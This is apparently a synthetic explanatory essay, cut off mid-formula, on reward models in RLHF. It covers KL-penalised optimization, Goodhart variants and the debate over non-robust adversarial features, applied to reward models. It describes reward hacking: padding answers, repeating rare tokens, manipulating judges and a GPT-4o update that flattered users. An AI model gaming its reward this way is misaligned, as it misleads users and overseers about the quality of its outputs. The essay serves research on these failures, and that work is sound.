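# Non-robust predictive features in reward models, and regressional versus extremal Goodhart

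## Reward models and the ways a proxy can fail

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single score for how good the response is. Developers train it on comparisons in which people say which of two responses they prefer, then use its scores to steer a language model toward the kind of response people would choose. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it became widely known with the release of ChatGPT. A persistent weakness of RLHF is that optimizing hard against a reward model often produces responses that score well but serve people badly. Researchers call this reward hacking, and an exploit is any output, or pattern in outputs, that raises the score without a matching gain in what the designers wanted.

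### From comparisons to a score

Most people can say which of two answers is more helpful, even though nobody can write down a formula for helpfulness. Lambert (2025) writes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a core reason comparison data work so well is that telling a good answer from a bad one is much easier than producing a good one. Lambert's *Lecture 2*, from the accompanying course, shows a typical pair of responses to a prompt asking for a one-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue. One response names Rayleigh scattering and explains that air molecules scatter short blue wavelengths more than longer ones. The other mentions "the atmosphere and stuff" and adds that it's basically just physics. The annotator picks the first. The training data include the prompt, the two responses and the choice, but not the annotator's reason.

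Turning choices into scores takes an assumption about how the two are related. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives every item a positive strength and sets the chance that a judge prefers A to B at A's strength divided by the sum of both strengths. If each strength is e raised to the power of a score r, this becomes

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

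When two responses have equal scores, the formula gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. The predictions depend only on the difference between the scores, so adding 100 to every score wouldn't change them, and a single score means nothing on its own. Lambert calls the formula a useful approximation rather than a law of nature.

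The network itself is usually a language model with one small extra layer, which converts the model's internal representation of the finished text into a number. For each pair in the data, training adjusts the weights so as to lower

loss = −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

The loss is about 0.13 if the chosen response scores two points higher than the rejected one, 0.69 if they tie, and 2.13 if the rejected response scores two points higher. Developers typically train on the data only once, because the model tends to overfit on further passes.

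This loss depends only on score differences within the collected pairs. A network can lower it by detecting accuracy or anything that accompanies accuracy in those pairs, such as length, a confident tone or tidy formatting. The loss doesn't directly constrain scores for responses unlike any in the data, so those scores depend on how the fitted weights happen to generalize.

### Two ways of optimizing against the score

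The simpler method is best-of-n. The developer samples n responses to a prompt, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest score. This does not change the language model itself.

Reinforcement learning changes the model. The model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm shifts the weights so that high-scoring responses become more likely, over and over across many prompts. Developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting away from the original model, so that the quantity to maximize is

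average reward − β × KL(new model, original model),

where β sets how much drift costs.

KL divergence, the second term, measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For a new distribution P and an original Q, it is the sum over all outputs x of P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)). The ratio P(x)/Q(x) is how many times more likely the new model is to produce x than the original was, and the divergence is the average logarithm of that ratio over outputs drawn from the new model. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Identical distributions have a divergence of zero. The measure is asymmetric, and *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* explains that it therefore severely penalizes the new model for doing things the original never does, but doesn't force it to keep doing everything the original did. A model that collapses onto one response the original gave one time in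 a hundred has a divergence of log 100, or about 4.6 nats.

The ideal solution to the penalized objective multiplies each response's original probability by e^(r/β) and rescales the results to sum to one. With β at 1, a three-point lead in score multiplies a response's odds against its rival by about 20. As β shrinks, probability concentrates on the highest-scoring responses. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses this reweighting as an idealized stand-in for reinforcement learning.

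For best-of-n the divergence follows from n alone. Suppose that one ranks every response the model might give by its score and assigns each a percentile v between 0 and 1. A single draw is equally likely to land anywhere in that range, while the highest of n draws lands at v with density n × v^(n−1). The KL divergence between those two distributions works out to

log n − (n−1)/n.

The standard formula for the KL divergence of best-of-n sampling, log n − (n − 1)/n, gives about 1.8 nats at n = 16, 5.9 at n = 1,000, and only 10 at n = 60,000. At large n, each further nat takes nearly three times as many samples. The formula treats the reward percentile as continuous, which fails when a few responses carry much of the probability. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that the formula is in general an upper bound on the true divergence. For example, if a model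 always gives the same answer to a prompt, picking the best of 16 changes nothing, and the true divergence is zero.

KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing reinforcement learning with best-of-n sampling. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that reinforcement learning takes far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve outputs and to overoptimize them. They also point out that a model can change in ways that don't affect the reward, which still increases the divergence.

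### Proxy reward, gold reward and true goal

The true goal is what the designers want from the outputs, and the proxy reward is the score they optimize in its place. In ordinary training, only the proxy is easy to measure, because having people judge enough outputs at every stage costs too much. For a long time, this kept researchers from measuring how the two diverge.

Gao and colleagues avoided the expense of human judges by using a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. This model labelled 100,000 comparisons, a tenth of which they held back for testing. Its score is the gold reward, the measure that an experiment takes as the truth. They trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the large model's labels, then optimized against the smaller models and tracked both their scores and the gold reward. Aouad and colleagues repeated the design at a larger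 scale, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, up to 300,000 comparisons and best-of-n up to n = 8,192.

The gold reward is the true objective only by stipulation, though. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up captures the mismatch between the reward model and its labels but leaves out the mismatch between the labels and what people intend. Their example of the latter is a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* also notes that people's preferences drift during labelling and depend on framing.

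An April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o shows what the second mismatch can do in a deployed model. Lambert recounts in *Lecture 9* that the update, trained in part on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, would validate almost anything a user said, including a claim to be a god. Offline benchmarks looked good and users in A/B tests preferred the new version, but expert testers had said it felt off. OpenAI shipped it on April 25 and rolled it back on April 28. A reward model that predicted the users' ratings perfectly might well have produced the same behavior.

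Overoptimization means optimizing a proxy past the point where the gold reward stops rising and begins to fall. Padding is a familiar example. According to Lambert, average users prefer longer, complete answers because these read as more thorough and trustworthy, so a reward model trained on such choices tends to score longer answers higher. At first, the optimized model turns curt replies into full ones, and both rewards rise. Then it starts to restate the question, add needless caveats and repeat its points at the end. The proxy reward keeps rising, but the added length no longer helps the reader, and eventually it wastes their time and makes the answer less clear. Padding is an exploit once it stops helping, but it becomes overoptimization only when the gold reward starts to fall. Gao and colleagues measured this rise and fall across many reward models.

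This resembles overfitting, but Lambert distinguishes the two in the over-optimization chapter of *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. An overfitted model does well on its training examples and badly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimized model scores better even on new prompts, but the score no longer tracks the goal. Lambert concludes that the problem is the metric, not generalization. That seems right for the language model but less clearly so for the reward model. In the experiments with a gold judge, the labels come directly from the gold scores, so any gap between proxy and gold arises because the smaller network fails either to fit those labels or to generalize from them to new outputs. The theory of Aouad and colleagues is consistent with this, since in their simplified model the KL divergence worth allowing grows with the amount of comparison data, though only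 logarithmically.

### Goodhart's law and its four kinds

The economist Charles Goodhart described the general pattern in 1975, when he observed in writing about British monetary policy that statistical regularities tend to collapse once someone puts pressure on them for control purposes. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

Neither wording explains why the measure fails. Scott Garrabrant distinguished four mechanisms of failure in 2017, and Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) developed them further in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. They use the term "Goodhart effect" for any case where optimization causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. The basketball examples below come from *New paper*, which the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published to announce the 2018 article.

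- Regressional Goodhart: selecting on an imperfect proxy also selects for its error, so the goal comes out lower than the proxy suggests. Height helps in basketball, but a random seven-footer in their twenties would probably not play as well as the best player, who is shorter.
- Extremal Goodhart: selection reaches a region where the relationship between proxy and goal differs from the one people observed. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 feet 11 inches, needed leg braces to walk.
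- Causal Goodhart: changing the proxy directly does not move the goal, because the two went together for another reason. Tall people tend to be better at basketball, but taking up basketball makes nobody taller.
- Adversarial Goodhart: another agent with different goals knows which measure is in use and arranges to do well on it. Aspiring professionals might simply lie about their height.

Manheim and Garrabrant add that the kinds of Goodhart failure often occur together. Gao and colleagues use answer length to illustrate two of them. If longer answers really were better throughout the training data, but stop being better at some length beyond it, the failure is extremal. If length and quality were correlated only because informative answers tend to be longer, then adding words without adding information is a causal failure, and it can begin at lengths well within the training data. Both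 failures may produce the same padded answer, so they can be hard to tell apart.

Gao and colleagues did not expect to see adversarial Goodhart in 2022 because they judged their models too weak for such strategies. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, already list manipulation of the judge as an established form of reward hacking. Most of the forms they list, however, begin with simpler surface traits, such as verbosity, that correlate with high scores but do not cause success at the task.

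Some exploits rely on patterns that were probably never signs of quality. Alongside verbose answers, Lambert mentions models that repeat rare tokens (the word fragments from which language models build text) because an accident of the reward model's training gave those tokens a high score. An annotator is unlikely to prefer an answer for containing them, whereas many annotators have preferred longer answers with good reason. Either exploit can raise the proxy while the gold reward falls, so the two scores alone can't distinguish them. The difference is whether the exploited pattern was ever a true sign of quality in the reward model's training data.

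## Adversarial examples as useful but brittle features

Researchers have argued over a very similar question about image classifiers since 2019. An adversarial example is an image altered so slightly that people notice no difference, but a classifier mislabels it, often with high confidence. The usual explanations treated these mistakes as flaws in the classifier, caused by overfitting or by the odd geometry of high-dimensional spaces. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that the altered patterns are often real evidence about the class. These patterns predict the label on new images as well as on the training images, so training for accuracy alone rewards a classifier for using them. But people cannot see the patterns, and a tiny change to the image can reverse them.

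*Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) later described the disagreement as a choice between two worlds. In World 1, the classifier gives weight to a pattern that doesn't predict the class on natural images, and the attacker exploits that model error (a "bug", in this literature). In World 2, the pattern does help predict the class, and the attacker flips it to indicate a different class. If World 1 fully explained adversarial examples, better-fitted models would eventually stop being vulnerable. In World 2, even a perfectly fitted model stays vulnerable, because its accuracy partly depends on the patterns that the attacker flips.

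### Useful and robustly useful features

Take a task with two equally common classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is any function f that turns an image x into a number, rescaled to have mean zero and variance one over the data. It may be something people have a word for, such as how furry an animal looks, or a weighted sum of pixels that nobody would notice. Ilyas and colleagues call a feature useful, to degree ρ, if

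E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0.

E is the average over the whole distribution of images and labels. With this scaling, it equals the correlation between the feature and the label. A correlation that appears only by chance in the training sample doesn't count.

A feature is robustly useful, to degree γ, if the correlation survives the worst change an attacker may make:

E[min over δ in Δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0.

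Δ is the set of allowed changes to an image, for example all changes below a certain size. A useful but non-robust feature is clearly positively correlated with the correct label on ordinary images, but an attacker can use changes in Δ to make the correlation negative, so the feature becomes evidence for the wrong class.

For linear features the loss of usefulness has a simple form, which Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, derived. Suppose the feature is a weighted sum of pixels with weights of total length one, divided by its standard deviation s over the data. If the attacker may move the image by a distance of up to ε, then

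usefulness under attack = E[y · f(x)] − ε/s.

Suppose two such features each have a correlation of 0.4 with the label, and ε is 0.5. If images vary a lot along the first feature's direction, with s = 5, its usefulness under attack is 0.4 − 0.5/5 = 0.3. If they vary little along the second feature's direction, with s = 0.5, its usefulness falls to 0.4 − 0.5/0.5 = −0.6, because a perturbation that is small relative to the whole image is large relative to the natural variation in that direction.

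Ordinary training cannot tell these two features apart. In the simplest version of the framework, a classifier adds up its features with weights w, and training minimizes

loss = −E[y · (b + Σ w · f(x))],

where b is a constant. Raising the weight on a feature lowers the loss in proportion to E[y · f(x)], and nothing in the expression depends on what happens to f when the image changes. Both features in the example are therefore worth the same. Adversarial training, the standard defence, replaces the loss on each image with the highest loss that any change in Δ can produce, and this penalizes reliance on the brittle feature.

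People choose the set of changes Δ based on which changes they think should make no difference, so the same feature can be robust under one choice of Δ and brittle under another. Ilyas and colleagues call adversarial examples a human phenomenon because, if accuracy is the only goal, a brittle pattern is as useful as a tail or a pair of ears.

### The relabelling experiment

The definitions leave open whether real image collections contain useful brittle features and whether classifiers use them. Ilyas and colleagues tested both on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes.

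1. Train an ordinary classifier on the correctly labelled images.
2. For each training image, pick a target class t. In one version t is random. In the other it is always the class after the true one in a fixed order, so every cat gets the target "deer" and every dog gets "frog".
3. Search for a small change to the image that makes the classifier answer t. The search, called projected gradient descent (PGD), repeatedly nudges the pixels in the direction that most favours t and keeps the total change within a fixed limit.
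4. Label the altered image t, even though it still looks like a cat or a dog.
5. Train a new classifier from scratch on these images and labels only.
6. Test it on clean, unaltered images with their true labels.

Step 3 limited the total distance to 0.5, on images made of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. Spread evenly, a distance of 0.5 changes each number by about 0.009, or roughly two of the 255 brightness steps in a digital image. To a person, nearly every label in the new training set is wrong.

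The new classifier nevertheless got 63.3% of clean test images right when the training targets were random and 43.7% when they were fixed. Normal training gives 95.3%, and guessing gives 10%. On a subset of ImageNet grouped into nine classes, the figures were 87.9% and 64.4%, compared with 96.6% for normal training.

The version with fixed targets is the more demanding test. Everything a person can see in its training images supports a consistent but wrong rule, such as labeling things that look like cats as deer. A classifier that learned only this rule would score close to zero on the true labels. The new classifier could also learn from the small changes to the images, which the original classifier treats as evidence of "deer", as it does features of real deer. Its answers matched the true labels 43.7% of the time and the shifted labels only 16.2% of the time, so it relied more on these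 small changes than on what a person can see.

Ilyas and colleagues also ran a control in which they made the changes in step 3 by attacking an adversarially trained classifier. That classifier makes little use of brittle features, so attacking it should add few of them to the images. With fixed targets, the new model scored 5.8% on the true labels and 65.5% on the shifted ones, so mislabelling alone doesn't produce the effect.

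The account also offers an explanation of why attacks transfer, meaning that an attack built against one model often fools another trained separately. Two models trained on images from the same source tend to learn the same useful patterns, including brittle ones, so a change that flips such a pattern misleads both. To check this, Ilyas and colleagues trained five different architectures on the fixed-target images built against one network. The architectures that reached higher accuracy on clean test images after this training were also fooled more often by the original network's adversarial examples. Five architectures are a small sample, but the pattern is what one would expect if the attack and the new training set both worked through shared features.

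### Perturbations that teach nothing

In August 2019 the online journal *Distill* published comments on the paper, together with replies. In one comment, *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) built adversarial examples that work through model errors alone. Of the comments, this was the strongest evidence against reading the original paper's title to mean that all adversarial examples are features.

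The method changes what the search in step 3 optimizes. Nakkiran trained ten more copies of the attacked network from different random starting points, then searched for a change that makes the attacked network predict t while the ten copies still predict the true class. Any pattern that pushes all the networks toward t would change the copies' predictions too, so the search avoids such patterns and relies on quirks of the attacked network.

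With the size of a change measured as total distance (L2), these attacks still fooled their target 99.3% of the time, but they made a freshly trained network give the same wrong answer only 1.7% of the time, compared with 82.5% for ordinary attacks of the same size. With a cap on the change to any single pixel value (L∞), the corresponding transfer rates were 0.8% and 52.1%. Nakkiran then repeated the relabelling experiment with fixed targets. The table compares these results with the original ones.

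| Source of the changes | Match with true labels | Match with shifted labels |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attack, L2 0.5 (Ilyas and colleagues) | 43.7% | 16.2% |
| Attack on an adversarially trained model (Ilyas and colleagues) | 5.8% | 65.5% |
| Ordinary attack, L2 2.5 (Nakkiran) | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Ordinary attack, L∞ 8/255 (Nakkiran) | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Non-transferring attack, L2 2.5 (Nakkiran) | 2.8% | 70.8% |
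| Non-transferring attack, L∞ 8/255 (Nakkiran) | 2.5% | 75.9% |

The new network learned almost nothing about the true classes from the non-transferring attacks. It learned to label images that visibly show cats as deer, so it scored well below chance on the true labels.

In their reply, Engstrom and colleagues said they had never meant to claim that all adversarial examples come from useful features, only that some do, so fixing every model error would not eliminate the problem. They also said Nakkiran's result supported them, because it showed that nothing can be learned from attacks that don't transfer. When they added these attacks to their earlier plot of learning against transfer, the new point fell on the same trend line. Their reply is fair, but it defends a weaker claim than the paper's title suggests. Whether an adversarial example comes from a useful feature or a model error depends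 on how the attacker searched for it.

The reply also pointed out that in the original fixed-target experiment the new model relied more on brittle evidence than on visible evidence. Nakkiran's own runs with ordinary attacks suggest that this is less general, since with the L∞ attack the model relied more on visible evidence, 40.4% to 23.7%. The two results don't conflict outright, because the attack sizes and networks differed, but they suggest that models can reliably learn brittle features without always relying on them more than on visible ones.

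Nakkiran added a toy problem in which the data contain no brittle feature in any ordinary sense. Each image is all black or all white, with a little random noise in every pixel, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple linear rule solves this problem and withstands changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. Nakkiran trained a standard network on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of them, including those with wrong labels. A change of only 0.01 per pixel then changed the network's answer on almost every test image. The network had still been robust after a single pass through the data. It became vulnerable by memorizing wrong labels, which required sharp bends in the function it computes. Engstrom and colleagues accepted the example, and noted that standard networks do not become vulnerable on these images without the label noise or the overfitting.

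### Trouble with the definition

Nakkiran also called the definition of a non-robust feature vacuous. For any robust feature f, one can define a function that equals f on every image the distribution can produce and −f on images just outside it. This function is exactly as useful as f, but a tiny perturbation that moves an image outside the distribution flips the function's sign. So by this definition, every dataset with a robust feature also has a non-robust one, whether or not any network would learn it.

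Goh found a milder form of the problem in linear features that separate trucks from frogs. Among the natural directions of variation in the images, the fine-grained ones were both less useful and less robust, and no single direction stood out as useful but brittle. Goh could build such a feature in two ways. One was to add up many weak, brittle directions, each slightly correlated with the label. The sum is useful and brittle, and it is close to what Ilyas and colleagues meant. The other was to mix a robust, useful feature with a useless, brittle one. The mixture also meets the definition, although its usefulness and brittleness come from different components.

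Engstrom and colleagues concede that the definition allows such mixtures but argue that the fixed-target experiment excludes them. An attack on a mixture would flip only the useless part. The useful part would still point to the original class, which now carries the wrong label, so a model trained on these images would fail on clean ones. The models in the experiment did not fail. Goh agrees that the experiment separates the two cases but considers finding a definition that does so an open problem.

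### Leaks and learning from mistakes

Two other comments offered different explanations of the relabelling result. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) asked whether robust features might account for it. With random targets, a robust feature starts out unrelated to the new label. The attack can't flip the feature, but it can push it slightly toward the target across many images, and that small, consistent shift may be enough for a classifier to learn from. Goh trained a linear classifier on only ten provably robust linear features and got 23.5% accuracy on clean images. The full result for random targets on CIFAR-10 was 63.3%. Goh compares the 23.5% with 88%, but that figure is for the ImageNet subset. The true leakage may be larger, because the test used only linear features.

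With fixed targets the same procedure gave 6.81%, below chance, as expected when robust features point to the wrong label. Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had designed the fixed-target version partly to rule out such leakage. Goh also concluded that the random-target result should be treated with caution and that the 43.7% for fixed targets is better supported.

Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, showed that the experiment works without perturbations. Wallace trained a network briefly, to 63.1% test accuracy, ran it on the 50,000 training images, and kept only the 18,768 it misclassified, with its incorrect labels. A new network trained on these images and labels reached 49.7% accuracy on the true test labels. In another variant, a network trained on handwritten digits assigned digit labels to pictures of clothing, and a second network trained on those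 pictures and labels classified real digits with 91% accuracy. Wallace concluded that the labels carry information about the model that produced them, so relabelling is an indirect form of distillation, in which one model is trained to imitate another.

Ilyas et al. replied that the distillation account restates their own hypothesis. The effect appears across different architectures, so the new model can't be copying the old one's weights and must be learning features, such as "a green background means frog". They added that Nakkiran's non-transferring images are just as consistent with the old model's answers but teach the new model nothing, which a pure distillation account would not lead us to expect.

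The reply seems right on the main point, that whatever passes from the old network to the new one has to predict the true labels of test images that neither trained on. However, Wallace's experiment doesn't show that these features are brittle, since people can easily see a feature like a green background. One of Wallace's illustrations used 32 random points in a plane with random labels, so there was no regularity to find. A second network trained only on the first one's adversarial examples still matched 23 of the 32 original labels, because it had recovered how the first network happened to fit those points. Without fresh test data, successful relearning doesn't show whether the second network learned a real feature or copied the first one's error.

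### Brittleness as a case of distribution shift

Another comment in the discussion argued that none of this was specific to tiny perturbations. Researchers studying distribution shift, meaning any difference between a model's training data and the data it later meets, had long attributed failures to superficial correlations that hold in some data but not in other data. On this view, adversarial examples would be the worst case of the same problem. Some superficial correlations are strong. Networks trained and tested on ImageNet images filtered to leave only the finest detail, which look plain grey to people, still reach 50% accuracy on the dataset's thousand classes. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, had already argued that adversarial examples and mistakes on randomly corrupted images are two forms of one phenomenon.

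On this view, the standard choice of Δ is far too narrow. Adversarial training protects against small changes to many pixels, but in one comparison it cut accuracy on foggy images from 85.7% to 55.3%. The trained model had swapped one kind of superficial evidence for another. Engstrom and colleagues agreed that small perturbations are a tiny part of what models should withstand. They objected only that most researchers had treated sensitivity to noise as a defect that would disappear in better models, not as a sign of useful features.

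### Tests since 2019

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) asked whether brittle features are useful to anything besides a supervised classifier. Following the recipe of Ilyas and colleagues, they built two versions of CIFAR-10, one with mainly robust features and one with mainly brittle ones. They trained networks on each version with ordinary supervised learning and with three methods that learn from images without labels, such as filling in hidden patches. They then fitted a simple classifier on top of each network and compared its accuracy with that of the same method trained on natural images. In the worst of the four cases, training on the robust version preserved 79% of the natural accuracy, while training on the brittle version preserved 31%. Attacks transferred well between supervised architectures but poorly between learning methods, even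 when the architecture was the same.

Li and colleagues conclude that brittle features are shortcuts tied to one way of learning. That is a reasonable description, but it changes the meaning of "useful", which originally required only a correlation with the label. A method that never sees labels is unlikely to preserve a faint pattern whose main value is in predicting them. The result shows that these features help only a narrow range of learning methods, but they still correlate with the label. Reward models learn from labelled comparisons, so the supervised case is the closer match for them, even though the underlying language model learned mostly without labels.

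In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) reproduced both sides of the 2019 exchange. Relabelled images from ordinary attacks gave 62.0% with random targets and 33.4% with fixed ones. Images built by Nakkiran's method gave 11.3% and 7.8%. To measure how common each kind of attack is, they then trained four more copies of every attacked network and recorded how far an attack moved the copies' average prediction, as a fraction of the usual distance between clean images of the two classes. A value near zero means the attack exploits something peculiar to one network.

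The result depends strongly on how much the attacker may change the image. When each pixel value could change by at most 1/255, 64% of successful attacks scored below 0.1 on this measure. The share fell to 40% at 3/255 and 0.2% at 8/255. A very small change is often enough to cause a model error, but when larger changes are allowed, the standard search mostly flips patterns that all the copies share.

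Two further results suggest that the kinds differ. Crawford and colleagues flipped, cropped, rotated and recoloured the attacked images slightly, as they had the training images. Ordinary attacks still worked 95% of the time, while 86% of the non-transferring ones reverted to the true class. They also tried a training method that favours solutions where small changes to the weights barely affect the loss. At 1/255 it cut the share of model errors from 64% to 28%, but the change needed to flip a shared feature stayed the same. However, they expect a continuous range between the two kinds, and their measure assumes that copies of a network end up with similar decision boundaries.

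A rival account attributes adversarial examples to superposition, the tendency of networks to represent more concepts than they have dimensions, so transfer may not reveal features of the data at all. Under superposition, the directions for different concepts can't all be perpendicular, so activating one concept slightly activates others. This interference is small on normal images, but an attacker can slightly change the activations of many unrelated concepts at once so that their side effects on the target add up. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) showed in toy networks that more superposition makes networks more vulnerable and that adversarial training reduces superposition. In a real image classifier, they could test only the effect of adversarial training, and only with an indirect measure of superposition, because no one has a way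 to control superposition there.

*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) studied how attacks transfer between networks, using an artificial task in which a formula gives the true class even after an attack. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded. When it had fewer, attacks worked, and how well they transferred depended on the correlations between the inputs. With independent inputs, separately trained networks arranged their concepts differently, and attacks transferred 5% of the time. With strongly correlated inputs, the networks learned nearly the same arrangement, and attacks transferred 98% of the time.

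This makes the transfer of attacks between networks weaker evidence that the attacks exploit useful features. In the artificial task, separately trained networks shared a weakness because the data had pushed them into the same encoding, which packed the inputs into too few dimensions. The inputs themselves were reliable evidence, and a network with more dimensions used them without this weakness. It is less clear how much of this applies to ordinary classifiers. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, interference between classes predicted the structure of attacks well when the researchers restricted the ten classes to two dimensions (a correlation of 0.89), but poorly when they allowed ten (0.16). Strong regularization, which also pushes networks toward fewer effective dimensions, brought the correlation back up to 0.79.

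Some adversarial examples exploit features and others are model errors, as Ilyas and colleagues accept, and Stevinson and colleagues report that the field no longer looks for a single cause. The remaining disagreement is over whether attacks that transfer flip brittle patterns present in natural images or exploit the way similar networks compress robust patterns. Relearning on clean test images is stronger evidence than transfer, because a new model can score well there only if the perturbations carry information about the true classes. But it may not distinguish between these two explanations. Gorton and Lewis suggest that a new model learns from the perturbations through interfering combinations of useful internal circuits, though they did not rerun the relabelling experiment to test this.

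## What it means for a reward model's feature to be brittle

Ilyas and colleagues call a feature useful if it correlates with an image's label. A reward model's training data don't include labels for single responses, only which of two responses someone preferred. The definition of usefulness extends fairly easily to pairs, but it is harder to say which changes to a response a feature should remain useful under.

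### Usefulness on pairs

Take a prompt with two responses, A and B, in random order. Let s be +1 if the annotator chose A and −1 if the annotator chose B. A feature f gives each response a number, and D = f(A) − f(B) is the difference, rescaled to have variance one. The feature is useful, to degree ρ, if

E[s · D] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0,

where E averages over the whole distribution of prompts and responses behind the comparisons, not only the pairs that developers happened to collect. Because s · D is the preferred response's value minus the rejected one's, usefulness is the preferred response's average lead. Suppose exactly one response in every pair contains a bulleted list, so that D is either +1 or −1. If the response with the list wins 60% of the time, the list has a usefulness of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2.

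If a reward model starts with all its feature weights at zero, the initial slope of the Bradley-Terry loss with respect to the weight on f is −E[s · D]/2. Increasing that weight therefore lowers the loss in proportion to the feature's usefulness, whether or not the feature is brittle, as with images. Later in training, a useful feature may gain little weight because other features already carry the same information.

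Because usefulness is calculated from differences between the two responses in a comparison, a feature on which they never differ has no usefulness, however much people care about it. For example, if none of the responses is gibberish, the comparisons contain no evidence that people dislike gibberish.

A feature is robustly useful if its lead survives the worst allowed change:

E[min of s · (f(A′) − f(B′))] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0,

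where A′ and B′ range over the versions of A and B that the allowed changes can produce. The label s stays the same throughout, so the formula makes sense only if the same response still deserves to win after the change. For images, a limit on pixel distance takes care of this. Text has no such distance, since inserting the word "not" can make a correct answer wrong, while a complete rewrite can leave the meaning alone.

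Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) criticized the small-distance rule even for images, arguing in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that real attackers seldom face it. For example, someone streaming a pirated boxing match can crop the picture heavily to get past an automatic filter, because the viewers only want to see the fight. They sorted attacks by what the attacker has to preserve, from undetectable changes to no restriction, and by whether the attacker chooses the starting point. A language model under optimization writes each response from scratch, so it chooses the starting point, which puts it near the unrestricted end.

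### Edits that preserve meaning

The allowed changes could be any edits that keep a response's meaning. For *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) built 28 transformations roughly on this principle, including paraphrases, typos and extra spaces around punctuation. Exact equivalence was hard to guarantee. For example, quotation marks around an answer keep its meaning but arguably make its style worse, so a lower score could be fair. The researchers therefore mostly applied the same change to both responses and checked whether the ranking stayed the same.

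One of their tests comes close to a pure case of a useful, brittle feature. In every mathematics pair of RewardBench, a standard test set for reward models, the preferred solution gives its final answer in a box and the rejected one gives it under a heading. Format therefore has a usefulness of 1, the maximum, on these pairs. Swapping the two formats cut ranking accuracy from above 95% to 73% in one case. The reward model responds to format, but it also uses other evidence, since 73% is still far above chance. The test doesn't show that format predicted preferences in the model's own training data, which Wu and colleagues offer only as a hypothesis.

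Other tests change one response at a time. *DynaCF* (2026) strips formatting, verbosity or tone from the preferred response, leaves the rejected one alone, and records how much the score gap changes and whether the ranking flips. It is hard to change only the intended attribute. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) asked a language model to reverse the sentiment of responses and change nothing else, and found that it also fixed typos and tidied the formatting. They therefore compare the rewritten response with a second rewrite that restores the original sentiment, so that both versions have had the same tidying. They prove that two conditions are sufficient, though not necessary, for the resulting estimate of sentiment's effect on the score to be right on average: the side effects don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, and they add to the score independently of sentiment.

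If the allowed changes are edits that preserve meaning, then any useful feature based on wording, layout, tone or filler is brittle. This test doesn't cover persuasive falsehoods, because turning a true answer into a false one changes its meaning.

### Distributions within a KL budget

Another candidate definition limits how far the whole distribution of outputs may move. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) in effect treats the proxy reward as the feature. It requires the proxy to correlate with the true reward on the outputs of some base model, and defines reward hacking as optimizing the proxy in a way that leaves the true reward lower than the base model's. In one of the paper's simulations, average vehicle speed is a good proxy for short commutes under ordinary driving, but cars optimized for it block the on-ramps, which keeps the highway fast and leaves other drivers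 stuck. In the paper's language-model experiment, a larger reward model stood in for the true reward, and optimization without any penalty cut the score from that substitute from 16.37 to 9.16.

Under this choice, the content can change too, so a persuasive falsehood can count as an exploit. But a KL budget only loosely limits how much behavior can change. Suppose the original model gives a certain kind of bad response once in a million times and the optimized model gives it one time in ten, while all other responses keep their relative probabilities. The optimized model's KL divergence from the original is only about 1.06 nats. Best-of-7 has a slightly larger divergence, 1.09 nats, yet it can make a one-in-a-million response at most seven times as likely. Gao and colleagues noted more generally that a small but well-targeted change can alter behavior substantially within a small KL budget.

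Laidlaw and colleagues prefer the chi-squared divergence, which is the average ratio of new to old probability over the new model's outputs, minus one. It grows with the ratio itself, whereas KL divergence grows only with the ratio's logarithm. In the example, the chi-squared divergence is about 10,000 for the model that gives the bad response one time in ten and about 2.8 for best-of-7.

With this measure one can calculate how much a correlation guarantees. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, considered every true reward that has correlation r with the proxy on the original model's outputs, and derived the worst case. If optimization raises the proxy by g, the true reward changes by at least

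r · g − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − g²),

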